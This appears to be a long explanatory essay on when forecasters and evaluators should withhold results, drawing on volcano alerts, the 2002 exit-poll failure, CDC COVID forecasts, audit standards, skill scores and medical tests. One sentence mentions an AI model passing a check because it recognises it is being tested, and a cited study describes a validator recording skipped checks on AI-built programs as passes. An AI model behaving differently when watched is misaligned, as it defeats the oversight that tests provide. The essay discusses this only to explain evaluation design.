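This goes wrong in the earlier example of a noisy predictor, where the forecast was 0.6 times the signal. Noise with a variance of 2 raised the mean squared error from 0.64 to 1.36, but the model's own error estimate would still be 0.64, because it came from the old, accurate data.

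Suppose the sensor sticks at three standard deviations above average. The model forecasts 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.8, so if the outcome is normally distributed, it gives a 99% chance of an above-average season. The stuck reading contains no information, so the real chance is 50%. Under Chow's rule, the forecaster would publish the 99% forecast unless the penalty for abstaining were close to zero.

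Confidence scores can also fail when the data change without any instrument breaking. In *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning*, Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2026) tested ways of choosing which forecasts to reject. One method rejects those with the widest uncertainty intervals, which are based on the model's recent errors. Their own method learns which patterns in recent data tend to precede large errors, and scores each case before the model forecasts. They developed it on one collection of series, adjusted it with early data from a second collection, and tested it on later data from the second. The table shows the average relative error on the remaining forecasts for one forecasting model and a set of monthly tourism series.

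| Share of forecasts rejected | Rejecting the widest intervals | Rejecting by recent patterns | Rejecting the worst with hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.288 | 0.288 | 0.288 |
| About 10% | 0.291 | 0.267 | 0.241 |
| About 20% | 0.304 | 0.249 | 0.214 |
| About 40% | 0.325 | 0.215 | 0.172 |

Withholding forecasts with wide intervals made the published forecasts worse, because forecasts with narrow intervals tended to have larger errors in these series. On the quarterly tourism series, the same rule helped slightly. The new method did better, but its rankings were less accurate before the researchers adjusted it to the new data, so it also depends on a relevant record.

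Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, explains that calibration, which makes stated probabilities more accurate on average, cannot by itself correct a bad ranking of cases by confidence. A model that states 90% confidence in every case and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot be used to identify the cases it gets wrong. Rabanser also shows that people can manipulate a model's uncertainty to hide errors or deny service while its accuracy stays high. For example, a lender could make a model abstain on applicants the lender wanted to turn away.

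A forecaster therefore needs a separate check on the input. Feng, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Time Series Forecasting under Future Uncertainty*, apply one before they consider confidence. They compress each input into a few numbers and measure how far these lie from the training data, allowing for normal variation in each direction. They reject the case if the distance is too great. Otherwise, they estimate the forecast's error variance and reject the case if that is too high.

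On one set of electricity-transformer readings, the average error was 0.234 when no forecasts were rejected. It fell to 0.223 with the novelty check alone, 0.208 with the ambiguity check alone and 0.201 with both. The two checks seem to catch partly different cases, though some of the combined gain may come from rejecting more forecasts. These were ordinary benchmark data, so the results don't show how well the novelty check would detect a broken instrument.

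A model can learn to recognise a fault from examples in its training data, but a fault that never appeared there is a harder problem. In *Controlled abstention neural networks for identifying skillful predictions for regression problems*, Barnes and Barnes (2021) included a test in which some of the ocean maps had corrupted pixels. Their abstaining networks did better than standard ones in artificial climate tests of this kind.

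Another check is whether the forecasts for related variables are consistent with each other. *Structure-Aware Graph Abstention for Reliable Selective Forecasting* (Xie and Alsinglawi, 2026) compared this check with a score for the forecast as a whole, using seven datasets and four forecasting models. On one dataset, when half the forecasts were kept, the consistency check gave a 25% lower error than the other score with one model, but a 33% higher error with another. In the second case, the error was also higher than without abstaining. Some thresholds set on earlier data accepted no forecasts on later data, which is safer than accepting all of them but leaves users without a forecast.

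Novelty checks can also reject good data. A strict check might discard accurate readings from a record-breaking El Niño, when the signal is most useful for a winter forecast. When a reading is unusual, it is worth looking at other instruments before deciding whether to discard it.

The opposite problem is a false reading that looks normal. A check for extreme values will miss a sensor stuck near its average, or a high score for a restaurant that cleaned up for an announced inspection. An AI model that behaves well because it recognises a test could also pass. Detecting these cases requires evidence from outside the signal, such as a second instrument or an unannounced visit.

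Once the evaluator has found a fault in a signal, it should ignore the probability based on that signal and apply Chow's rule to the remaining evidence. If 2% of the town's water samples are normally contaminated, the laboratory could justify an all-clear without a working test, provided it said that the verdict rested on past rates, but it should abstain if the usual rate is 5%. The usual rate is a poor guide if the fault itself suggests contamination, for example because a flood both damaged the instrument and polluted the water.

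## Publishing a no-verdict result

An evaluator who decides to abstain still has to tell people, and a blank space where a result used to be tells them very little. In early 2020 seismic data stopped arriving from Westdahl, a volcano in Alaska's Aleutian Islands, because of equipment problems. The Alaska Volcano Observatory's *Volcano Observatory Notice for Aviation (VONA)* (2020) dealt with this in two short paragraphs. It comes close to covering the five things a usable no-verdict notice should contain:

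1. The signal that failed, which was the real-time seismic data.
2. The conclusion withheld, which was that the volcano was at its normal background state.
3. What still stood. The observatory thought it might still detect an eruption quickly from distant seismic and low-frequency sound networks, lightning and satellite data.
4. What users should do in the meantime. The notice is weakest here, because it changed the aviation colour code to "unassigned" without advising pilots what to do differently.
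5. What would restore the output. Repairs weren't feasible in winter, so the observatory planned field work for April and the summer.

Without the second and third items, a pilot might take the loss of data to mean that an eruption was likely, or that nobody would notice one.

### Withholding the all-clear but not the warnings

The observatory based this decision on a published definition. The US Geological Survey (USGS), which runs the observatory with a university and a state agency, has four volcano alert levels, which in rising order are normal, advisory, watch and warning. It lists a volcano as "unassigned" if ground-based instruments are insufficient to establish that the volcano is at its typical background level of activity. If satellites, distant seismic networks or eyewitnesses then detect activity, the observatory assigns an alert level. When the activity dies down, the volcano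 goes back to unassigned without passing through normal.

In 2026, USGS had no real-time monitoring network at Kupreanof, a volcano on the Alaska Peninsula, and the closest working seismometers were about 17 miles away. On 8 May, while the volcano was still unassigned, the Alaska Volcano Observatory (2026) reported increases in earthquakes and sulphur dioxide but said the data did not suggest an imminent eruption. Four days later, the observatory's *Volcanic Activity Notice* (2026) raised the level to advisory.

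By September the earthquakes had declined and gas emissions were back at background levels, but the Alaska Volcano Observatory lowered Kupreanof's alert level to unassigned instead of normal, citing insufficient ground-based data. The temporary station it had installed over the summer sent data only intermittently to save its battery.

Treating warnings and all-clears differently makes sense because a weak instrument can reveal a problem but can't rule one out. Ruling one out requires high sensitivity, the probability that a test detects a problem that exists. Suppose a volcano has a 5% chance of being restless. Local seismometers would detect 95% of unrest and satellites only 20%, and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm when the volcano is quiet.

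| Instrument | Chance of unrest after a detection | Chance of unrest after no detection |
|---|---|---|
| Local seismometers | 83% | 0.3% |
| Satellites | 51% | 4.1% |

A satellite detection raises the chance of unrest tenfold, but the lack of one barely lowers it. An observatory that has only satellites can therefore have good reason to issue a warning but almost none to issue an all-clear. Whether 51% is high enough for a warning depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do, as in Chow's rule.

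This arrangement also needs a low false-alarm rate. If the satellites gave a false alarm 10% of the time, a detection would raise the chance of unrest to only about 10%, so a warning based on it would be of little use.

An observatory can sometimes still justify giving an all-clear after losing some of its instruments. During a partial outage in April 2026, the Hawaiian Volcano Observatory judged that its remaining data were enough to detect major changes at Hawaii's volcanoes. It told users to expect gaps in the data on its website and continued its regular updates.

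### The exit polls of 2002

Voter News Service (VNS) had no published definition to apply when its system failed. VNS was owned by six news organisations (ABC, CBS, NBC, CNN, Fox and the Associated Press) and interviewed American voters as they left polling places. In the 2000 presidential election, the television networks used its data to announce first that Al Gore had won Florida and then that George W. Bush had, before deciding the state was too close to call. VNS responded by rebuilding its computer system.

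On 5 November 2002, the day of the midterm elections, Voter News Service announced that it was not satisfied with the accuracy of its exit-poll analysis and would not publish its state and national surveys of voter attitudes that night. According to the announcement, available on Scoop as *Voter News Service Statement*, staff were collecting the data but the new computer system was not analysing them properly.

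The members made the decision that afternoon on the statisticians' advice. "There was no debate, even. We just said no," an NBC executive said in the Los Angeles Times' *Networks, Voters Forced to Wait for Count as Exit Poll System Collapses* (2002). The test for the problem was informal. Ted Savaglio, the director of VNS, said a number much larger than any in the past would reveal it.

Failing that test is a good reason to look for a fault, but a real landslide could also produce numbers outside the historical range. VNS's knowledge of its own system gave it better grounds for doubt. Savaglio said in Broadcasting & Cable's *Election error time for VNS* (2002) that the processing program was unfinished and there had been no time for a proper rehearsal.

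VNS still gave its members a vote count and projections of winners. According to Fox News' *Voter News Service Abandons National Exit Poll Operation*, the count slowed when an automated system overloaded, and CBS and NBC switched to the Associated Press count. The two networks planned to explain why people had voted as they did using a joint poll from the previous weekend that asked the same questions as the exit poll. Fox had telephone polls from ten states, and CNN had stationed more than 600 people at precincts in ten states to report the votes.

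In its statement, VNS identified the faulty component and the results it was withholding, but did not say whether or when it might release them. The interviews turned out to be recoverable because most interviewers had mailed in their paper questionnaires after the election, as they had been trained to do, according to the guide to the data (Voter News Service, 2003). VNS obtained questionnaires from 200 of the 250 precincts in the national sample and had typists enter each one twice to catch errors.

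Fifty missing precincts was a large gap, since recent exit polls had lost at most 4% of theirs. But the other 200 closely resembled the full sample in racial make-up, urbanity and past voting, and VNS adjusted the weights for the small differences. With no deadline, VNS could also process every questionnaire it received instead of a subsample. This gave it more than 17,000 respondents, compared with 10,000 in each of the 1994 and 1998 midterms.

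Four academics reviewed the data, judged them comparable in quality to earlier exit polls and recommended releasing them. A public archive released them in October 2003 and warned users to be careful with regional results and groups concentrated in a few precincts. The delay did researchers little harm, but the results came far too late for election-night viewers.

### The end of COVID-19 case forecasts

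A slower failure led the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to withdraw a forecast during the pandemic. Each week the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a research consortium, combined forecasts from many teams into an "ensemble" that predicted cases, hospital admissions and deaths up to four weeks ahead. The CDC published the ensemble.

The Hub was the first to cut back, removing case forecasts for three and four weeks ahead from the official ensemble in September 2021 and those for two weeks ahead later that month. It also limited hospital forecasts to 14 days. Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues (2021), who included the Hub's leaders, based these decisions partly on the share of outcomes that fell inside the forecast's 95% prediction interval, which should be 95%. They considered a forecast reliable enough to publish if this share never stayed below half for more than three weeks in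 a row. They admitted that they had set no criteria in advance and chose this "informal 'rule'" after looking at the results.

Requiring several bad weeks in a row was sensible. Cases in different states tend to rise together, so a single surprising week can make a sound forecast look bad across the country. The forecasts had failed for longer than that, in more than one wave.

The CDC then withdrew the remaining case forecasts. It explained in the U.S. Department of Health & Human Services' *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2022), dated 26 January, that reported case counts had fallen outside the prediction intervals more often than expected at every range from one to four weeks. The CDC would keep collecting and analysing case forecasts but would not summarise them until it saw "sustained improvements in performance". Forecasts of deaths and hospital admissions remained available, with a warning not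 to rely on the ensemble for decisions about rapid changes in trends.

The notice covers nearly everything a user needs, but it attaches no number or review date to "sustained improvements." The case forecasts did not return. CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasting and Mathematical Modeling* says they stopped in February 2022, while a later evaluation by CDC staff and Hub researchers says the agency stopped posting them in December 2021.

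That evaluation, *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024), analysed 9.7 million case forecasts. It compared each team's model with a simple baseline that repeats the latest week's count for the next four weeks, with an uncertainty range based on how much past counts had changed. The score rewarded narrow prediction intervals but penalised those that missed the outcome.

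Only seven of the 22 teams' models beat the baseline in state and territory forecasts, and 11 beat it in national forecasts. According to the paper's abstract, most case forecasts outperformed the baseline, which is hard to reconcile with these counts.

The ensemble was one of the models that beat the baseline at both levels, so a rule to publish any model that did so would have kept it. Its main fault was overconfidence when cases were changing fast. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, fewer than half of the states' case counts fell inside its 95% intervals, even one week ahead. The last ensemble forecast the CDC posted, in December 2021 as the Omicron variant was spreading, had the worst scores of the whole period. In most places, the reported cases fell outside its intervals at every range.

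The CDC could have published the same forecasts with wider intervals, which would have been closer to a seasonal forecaster's "equal chances" than to no verdict. Wide intervals were the only reason the baseline beat most teams when cases were rising or falling. But Reich and colleagues worried that this correction might make the ensemble's intervals too wide to be useful. Such a forecast would have added little to the latest case count for people who wanted advance notice of a surge.

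Publishing only the forecasts of rising cases, following the example of the volcano warnings, would not have helped either. Lopez and colleagues found that the teams most often predicted an increase when a wave was already at its peak.

### Withholding one conclusion or the whole report

The CDC withdrew case forecasts but kept those for deaths and hospital admissions. An evaluator may likewise be able to withhold one conclusion and keep the others, depending on how much of the evaluation the failure affects. Auditors have a formal test for this.

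An auditor normally gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are free from material misstatement, meaning errors large enough to influence people who rely on the accounts. The Irish version of International Standard on Auditing 705, IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), requires the auditor to modify the opinion if the auditor finds material misstatement or cannot get enough evidence to conclude that there is none. The kind of modification depends on which of these applies and on whether the effects are "pervasive".

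| What the auditor knows | Effects material but not pervasive | Effects material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence shows misstatement | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The evidence is insufficient | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

In a qualified opinion, the auditor vouches for the accounts apart from a stated problem. The auditor can also issue a disclaimer, which means publishing a report without giving an opinion on the accounts.

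The auditor decides whether the effects are pervasive, using a definition reproduced in IRBA's *ISA 705 (Revised), Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report*. Effects are pervasive if they extend beyond particular items in the accounts, are limited to particular items but could represent a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concern disclosures that readers need in order to understand the accounts. An auditor would probably qualify the opinion if they could not count the stock in one small warehouse, and would probably disclaim an opinion if a fire had destroyed most of the company's records.

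When evidence is missing, the auditor has to show only how large the effects of undetected errors could be, not that the accounts contain any errors.

The same test helps explain why the CDC could keep its death forecasts. The models behind them generally used reported cases as an input, because deaths follow cases. Being unable to predict next month's cases did not affect that input. If the case reports had become unreliable, the death forecasts could have become unreliable too, and the CDC might have had to withdraw them as well.

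VNS's choice of what to withhold is harder to defend. It withheld the surveys of voter attitudes, but according to Fox News, its members still had limited exit-poll information to guide their projections of individual races. If the new system was mishandling the interviews, those projections needed a separate check. Several networks in effect made one by waiting for actual votes.

### What silence costs

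Withholding a result can let rumours last longer. In December 2025 a power cut stopped seismic data from Aniakchak, another Alaskan volcano. The Alaska Volcano Observatory's *Volcanic Activity Notice* (2025) warned that staff could no longer "quickly confirm or dismiss reports of activity". The observatory's *Information Statement* (2022) gave a similar warning when a broken telecommunications link cut off nine volcanoes, with no estimate of when it would work again. If a pilot had mistaken a cloud for ash during either outage, the report could have caused more disruption because the observatory would have taken longer to correct it.

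People may also turn to worse sources. Six days after the 2002 election, Kane (2002), in *Voter News Service sitting on Election Day data*, reported that parties, pundits and news organisations were scrambling to understand the result from other data, such as precinct turnout. Turnout shows where people voted but is a poor guide to why. To find out who had won, however, people could use the vote count, which was slower than exit polls but more reliable. Broadcasting & Cable suggested that the missing data had probably helped the networks to be cautious.

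A notice can reduce this drawback by naming the best substitute for each withheld result. For COVID-19, Lopez and colleagues recommended reading case, hospital and death data together instead of relying on a case forecast alone.

A third drawback is that readers may suspect the publisher of hiding bad news. The news site Scoop linked to Kane's article under its own heading, "What Is The Voter News Service Hiding?" The article's explanation is more mundane. VNS was still working out whether to process the data. One heading can't show how many people were suspicious, but suspicion is reasonable when a publisher can choose what to withhold.

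Suppose 20% of an organisation's results are bad news. If it withholds half of the bad results and a tenth of the good ones, 56% of what it withholds is bad news, and readers are right to take silence as a bad sign. If it withholds a tenth of each, only 20% of what it withholds is bad news, the same as for its results overall, so readers can't infer anything about a result from silence.

An organisation can come close to the second case by fixing a rule in advance, as long as the trigger doesn't depend on whether the result is welcome. The USGS definition meets this condition when a seismic link fails, because the volcano becomes unassigned whatever the instruments would have shown. The auditing standard goes further by separating bad news from missing evidence. An auditor with evidence of material and pervasive misstatement must issue an adverse opinion rather than a disclaimer.

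The VNS test depended on the result, because it treated surprising numbers as suspect. A rule based on whether the software had passed a rehearsal with known data would have been easier to defend. The Hub chose its informal rule after seeing which forecasts had done badly, so outsiders cannot know whether it would have applied the same rule to a forecast it wanted to keep.

Openness can partly substitute for a rule where none exists. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub kept its full archive public and says it continued generating ensemble case forecasts until February 2023, so anyone could check whether withdrawing them had been justified. An independent panel reviewed VNS's decision, but only months later.

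The rule should also cover when to resume publishing, because a publisher that can choose when to resume can wait for a flattering result. Reich and colleagues gave a better condition than the CDC's "sustained improvements". They wanted to see good forecasts through the rise and fall of another wave, since the longer-range forecasts could look accurate for months before failing again.

Fixed rules still require judgement, because someone has to decide what counts as "sufficient" or "pervasive". They can also seem too strict in a particular case. At Kupreanof in September 2026, the available evidence suggested that the unrest had ended, but the rule did not allow the observatory to call the volcano normal. The observatory reported that activity had declined to background levels and that the rising magma had probably stalled, but it left the official level unassigned.

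## Scoring forecasters who abstain

A forecaster can follow a published rule and still abstain too often or too rarely. The forecaster's record can show which, but the result depends on how the scorer treats cases without a forecast.

### Two scores from one map

The Climate Prediction Center (CPC) grades its seasonal outlooks with the Heidke skill score. This compares the number of correct forecasts with the number that random guessing would get right:

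100 × (H − E) / (T − E)

*T* is the number of areas, *H* is the number where the favoured category occurred, and *E* is the number of hits expected by chance, which is a third of *T* when there are three categories. A perfect map scores 100, and guessing scores 0 on average. The Climate Prediction Center gives −50 as the worst possible score, for a map that is wrong everywhere.

An equal-chances area has no favoured category, so its forecast is neither right nor wrong. NOAA's *Seasonal Verification Part 2* explains that the CPC therefore calculates the score twice, once leaving these areas out and once counting each as a third of a hit.

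Suppose a map has 100 areas. The forecasters favour a category in 40 of them, get 20 right, and assign equal chances to every category in the other 60. On the 40 areas alone, chance would produce 13.3 hits, so the score is 100 × (20 − 13.3)/(40 − 13.3), or 25. On all 100 areas, the equal-chances areas add 20 hits, for a total of 40, and chance would produce 33.3. The score is then 100 × (40 − 33.3)/(100 − 33.3), or 10.

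Now suppose the forecasters had also favoured a category in 30 of the 60 equal-chances areas, and got 12 of those right.

| | 40 areas forecast | 70 areas forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Correct forecasts | 20 | 32 |
| Score on forecast areas only | 25 | 18.6 |
| Score on all areas | 10 | 13 |

The extra forecasts were right 40% of the time. That is better than guessing, so they raise the score on all areas, but it is worse than the forecasters' 50% on the original 40, so they lower the score on forecast areas. The same happens when a forecaster adds any set of forecasts whose hit rate lies between one third and the forecaster's existing average.

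The score on all areas equals the score on forecast areas multiplied by coverage, the share of areas with an informative forecast. This is because equal-chances areas add the same amount to *H* as to *E*, which leaves the numerator unchanged but increases the denominator. In the example, the score on all areas is 25 × 0.4 = 10.

### Incentives to say too little or too much

NOAA concludes that the score on forecast areas favours caution and the score on all areas favours risk. A forecaster gets the highest score on forecast areas by making predictions only for the small regions where they are most confident, and on all areas by making one wherever they think there is a signal, however weak.

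Both incentives can be extreme. A forecaster could make a forecast for one area, with a 70% chance of being right, and mark the other 99 as "equal chances". The expected score on forecast areas would be 55, more than twice the average of about 22 that NOAA gives for the CPC's temperature outlooks since 1995. On all areas, the same map would have an expected score of only 0.55.

The score on all areas never gives a forecaster a reason to abstain. A pure guess has the same expected score as a forecast of equal chances, and any real information raises it. The Heidke score also ignores the stated probability, so a forecast of 34% counts as much as one of 70%.

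*U.S. Temperature Forecasts Skill 2.0 (Updated Observational Dataset)* describes NOAA's official measure of its seasonal temperature outlooks as a 48-month running mean of the Heidke score "for regions where predictions are made". A forecaster who only wanted to raise that score would abstain, by issuing "equal chances", more often than users would want.

The CPC's forecasters don't seem to have done this, because Baxter found that they issued equal chances less often after 2006. One reason may be that users wanted more of the map filled in. *Recent Developments in Operational Long-Range Prediction at CPC*, a conference abstract, judges forecasts by their Heidke score and by the area with non-random probabilities, and notes that users had demanded both.

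### Scores from real seasons

The table shows both scores for several outlooks. The figures for winter 2021–22 come from WeatherNation's *Grading the Winter 2021-22 Outlook* (2022), a reprint of a NOAA post. Those for the following winter come from NOAA's *Verification of the 2022-2023 U.S. winter outlook*, and the Alaskan figures come from the Climate Prediction Center's *Alaska Seasonal Forecast Verification*. For the two winters, dividing one score by the other gives the approximate coverage.

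| Outlook | Score on forecast areas | Score on all areas | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contiguous US temperature, winter 2021–22 | 26 | 21 | about 81% |
| Contiguous US precipitation, winter 2021–22 | 21 | 13 | about 62% |
| Contiguous US temperature, winter 2022–23 | nearly 39 | nearly 30 | about 77% |
| Contiguous US precipitation, winter 2022–23 | 12 | 9 | about 75% |
| Alaska temperature, April–June 2026 | −23.6 | −11.1 | 47% |
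| Alaska precipitation, April–June 2026 | 80.9 | 28.7 | 35% |

The Alaskan precipitation outlook was right in about 87% of the areas where it favoured a category. Counting only areas with a forecast, it scored twice as high as the 2022–23 temperature outlook, but the two scored about the same over their whole maps. Someone in an area with a forecast was much better off with the Alaskan outlook. The whole-map score is the better guide for an agency that has to serve everyone on the map.

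Alaska's temperature outlook did worse than guessing where it favoured a category, because that category occurred in only about 18% of those areas. The outlook gave equal chances for the other half of the map, which roughly halved how far its score over all areas fell below that of guessing.

Scores for a single period vary too much to show whether a forecaster abstains too often. The Climate Prediction Center's *Contiguous U.S. Gridded Monthly Verifications* gives the monthly temperature outlook for March 2026 a score of 95.5 on forecast areas. The Center reported 25.4 for June, although coverage was similar (72% in March and 75% in June).

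### Scoring the probabilities

The Heidke score treats a near miss like a complete miss. If forecasters favour a warm winter, a near-normal winter counts against them as much as a cold one. A reader who commented on NOAA's review of winter 2022–23 argued that only the opposite extreme should count as wrong.

The ranked probability score takes account of both the stated probabilities and the order of the categories. For a rainfall forecast, let *F*₁ be the forecast probability of a dry season and *F*₂ the probability of a season that is either dry or near normal. *O*₁ and *O*₂ are 1 if those events happen and 0 if they don't. The score is:

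(F₁ − O₁)² + (F₂ − O₂)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 50% dry, 30% near normal and 20% wet has an *F*₁ of 0.5 and an *F*₂ of 0.8. If the season is wet, both *O*s are 0 and the score is 0.5² + 0.8², or 0.89.

| | Forecast of 50/30/20 | Equal chances |
|---|---|---|
| Score if the season is dry | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Score if it is near normal | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Score if it is wet | 0.89 | 0.56 |
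| Average if the true chances are 50/30/20 | 0.41 | 0.456 |
| Average if the true chances are equal | 0.49 | 0.444 |

On average, the informative forecast scores better than equal chances if the signal is real and worse if it is empty. The ranked probability score is proper, which means forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. Equal chances is therefore the best forecast only when the forecaster thinks the three outcomes are equally likely.

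The ranked probability skill score gives the improvement over climatology as a share of climatology's score. In the example, it is 0.10 if the signal is real and −0.10 if it is empty. NOAA mapped this score for the CPC's seasonal forecasts from 1995 to 2014. The score was above zero over much of the Southwest but near or slightly below zero over the Central Plains, where a forecast of equal chances would have done about as well.

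A proper score encourages honest abstention only if the scorer includes every area. Suppose the true chances are 50/30/20 percent in half the areas and 40/33.3/26.7 percent in the rest, where the signal is weak. Honest forecasts everywhere give an average score of 0.423, where lower is better. Issuing equal chances in the weak-signal areas raises the average over all areas to 0.427. But if the scorer counts only areas with an informative forecast, the average falls to 0.41. The forecaster then gains by withholding useful odds, as also happens when the Heidke score is calculated only over areas with a forecast.

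### Coverage and selective risk

Machine-learning researchers describe the same trade-off using coverage and selective risk, which is the average error on the cases a forecaster did not abstain from. If each wrong category counts as one error, selective risk in the 100-area example is 20/40, or 50%, at 40% coverage and 38/70, or 54%, at 70% coverage. If the forecasters guessed in the last 30 areas and got ten right, it would rise to 58% at full coverage.

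Plotting these values against coverage gives a risk-coverage curve, which allows a fair comparison between forecasters who abstain at different rates. Suppose a rival has a selective risk of 52% at 60% coverage. The original forecasters' selective risk was 50%, but it would have been about 53% if they had forecast 60 areas, so the rival did slightly better at the same coverage.

*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) describes rejecting more cases as reducing both selective risk and coverage. Selective risk falls, however, only if the forecaster abstains on the harder cases, and Inácio and colleagues caution that wide uncertainty intervals do not always identify those cases. They also compared each method with random rejection, which on average leaves selective risk unchanged. Random rejection is a useful minimum standard because a forecaster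 who can't beat it gives up coverage without reducing selective risk.

Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that this gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. At low coverage, few forecasts are published, so one error is a large share of them.

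For example, suppose two forecasters each rank 20 forecasts from most to least confident. Forecaster A gets only the first and last wrong. Forecaster B gets the ninth, tenth and eleventh wrong. B makes more errors and is slightly worse at telling right forecasts from wrong ones. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong forecast, A is more confident in the right one 50% of the time and B 47%. Yet B appears better because its average selective risk is 0.12, compared with 0.18 for A.

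Traub and colleagues propose instead averaging the share of *all* cases that are both published and wrong. This gives 0.053 for A and 0.083 for B, which puts A ahead. When they ranked 13 ways of measuring confidence on six image datasets, the new average changed the top three on five of them. On one dataset, the old average gave a better score to a method that was less accurate and worse at ranking its errors. A few confident errors out of 446 had distorted the result, and they were on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled. The old average can therefore penalise a forecaster for mistakes in the labels.

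The criticism is convincing for comparisons across all thresholds, but less relevant to someone who has already chosen a level of coverage. A user who wants only the eight most confident forecasts should prefer B, who gets all eight right. Traub and colleagues accept that selective risk is useful at a chosen threshold. Readers also need a coverage figure to interpret Traub and colleagues' measure at any single threshold, because a forecaster who publishes nothing has no published errors.

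A risk-coverage curve can't show how much coverage is enough, because that depends on the penalty for abstaining. Suppose, as in Chow's rule, that an error has a penalty of 1 and an abstention has a penalty of *c*. Forecasting the 30 extra areas in the earlier example adds 18 errors and removes 30 abstentions, so it lowers the total penalty if *c* is above 0.6. If the scorer and users can agree on *c*, the total penalty is a better basis for judging abstention than either Heidke score.

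### Comparing forecasters with missing forecasts

Forecasters are harder to compare when they choose which cases to skip. Suppose one team forecasts all 100 weeks of an epidemic and a second forecasts only the 60 calm ones. In the calm weeks, the first team has an average error score of 0.30 and the second has 0.32, where lower is better. In the 40 turbulent weeks, the first team averages 0.42, and climatology would average 0.44.

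| Method of comparison | Team that forecasts every week | Selective team |
|---|---|---|
| Average of each team's own forecasts | 0.348 | 0.320 |
| Average over the weeks that both forecast | 0.300 | 0.320 |
| Average with skipped weeks given climatology's score | 0.348 | 0.368 |

The selective team looks better only if the scorer ignores the weeks that team skipped. It was less accurate in the weeks when both teams made a forecast, and its advantage comes entirely from skipping the hard weeks.

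Researchers who evaluated the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's models used pairwise comparison, because teams joined at different times and did not all forecast every place each week. For each pair of models, they divided one model's average score by the other's, using only the forecasts both had made. In the example this ratio is 0.30/0.32, or 0.94. They then took the geometric mean of each model's ratios with all the others, and divided it by the same figure for a simple baseline model. A result below 1 means the model did better than the baseline.

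Pairwise comparison works well when forecasts are missing for reasons unrelated to difficulty, such as a team joining late. It is less useful for judging abstention, because it doesn't measure how a team would have done in the weeks it skipped. The ratio would still be 0.94 however badly the selective team would have forecast the turbulent weeks.

The organiser of a forecasting tournament can instead fill in a score for each skipped question. If that score is the median competitor's, anyone who expects to do worse than the median benefits from skipping, even if their forecast would have contained useful information. In the example, a median of 0.38 for the turbulent weeks would give the selective team an overall average of 0.344 and put it narrowly ahead. Filling in climatology's score is better, because skipping then helps only those who expect to do worse than climatology, and they should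 abstain. But this treats a skipped question as a forecast of equal chances, which is unfair to a forecaster who abstained because climatology was out of date.

Another option is to require forecasters to answer a minimum share of the questions. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since a forecaster who must answer 80% of the questions can still skip the hardest 20%.

### Inconclusive medical tests

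Medical researchers face the same problem when a test has no clear result. *Diagnostic accuracy studies* (Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues, 2013) separates invalid results from valid but inconclusive ones. A contaminated urine sample gives an invalid result, and repeating the test may solve the problem. A reading between the normal and abnormal ranges is valid, and repeating the test should give a similar result. An invalid result is like a broken sensor in forecasting, while a valid result that leaves the odds of disease unchanged is like a forecast of equal chances.

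Their main example is a study of CT scans for bladder cancer.

| Scan result | Patients with cancer | Patients without cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 130 | 1 |
| Inconclusive | 10 | 101 |
| Negative | 8 | 497 |

If the researchers leave out the 111 inconclusive scans, the test detects 94% of cancers, and 99% of the patients with a positive result have cancer. But doctors would still have to examine the patients with inconclusive scans, because missing a cancer is so harmful. If the researchers therefore count those scans as positive, the share of positive patients who have cancer falls to 58%, and the share of healthy patients whom the test correctly clears falls from almost 100% to 83%.

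Shinkins and colleagues recommend analysing inconclusive results according to how doctors would treat the patients. They also discuss reporting the share of all scans that gave a correct answer. Here that share is 84%, compared with 99% when the inconclusive scans are left out. They warn that readers may ignore an unfamiliar extra figure.

The inconclusive scans contain information. About 20% of all the patients had cancer, compared with 9% of those with an inconclusive scan and 1.6% of those with a negative one. An inconclusive scan should therefore make a doctor less worried than before the test, but much more worried than a negative scan would. Leaving out the patients with inconclusive scans discards that information, and treating their scans as negative would be dangerous.

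Invalid results can be informative too. Shinkins and colleagues cite a study of heart ultrasound in which heavy calcium deposits on the valve made some images unreadable. Whether an image was readable depended on the patient's condition, so the readable images were not a fair sample. Researchers often leave out the details readers need to spot this. In 22 reviews covering 1,156 studies of diagnostic tests, only 35% of the studies adequately reported whether they had inconclusive or missing results.

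Recording a missing result as a pass is worse than leaving it out. Xu (2026), in *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite*, examined automatic checks on programs that an AI agent builds for users. The system skipped some checks when it classified a program as unsafe to test, and recorded each skipped check as a pass. It skipped them on 144 of 895 broken programs and one of 972 acceptable ones, so even a perfect check of this kind could catch only about 84% of the broken programs. These totals combine four runs that may have included some of the same programs, but each run showed the same pattern. Xu recommends recording separately whether a check found a problem, ran without finding one, or did not run.

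### What an auditor should check

An auditor cannot tell from the published results alone whether a forecaster or evaluator abstains appropriately. The following checks cover the main ways abstention can mislead.

1. **The full list of cases.** The auditor should start from every case that was due for a result and confirm that each has one of three labels: an informative result, equal chances or no verdict. Checks that never ran need their own label, so that nobody can count them as passes.

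2. **Coverage beside every score.** A rising score with falling coverage may only mean that the forecaster has stopped attempting hard cases. Comparisons between forecasters should use the same cases or the same coverage.

3. **When and why the forecaster abstained.** The record should show that the decision came before the outcome was known. An auditor should be suspicious if the stated reasons change from case to case while the available evidence stays similar.

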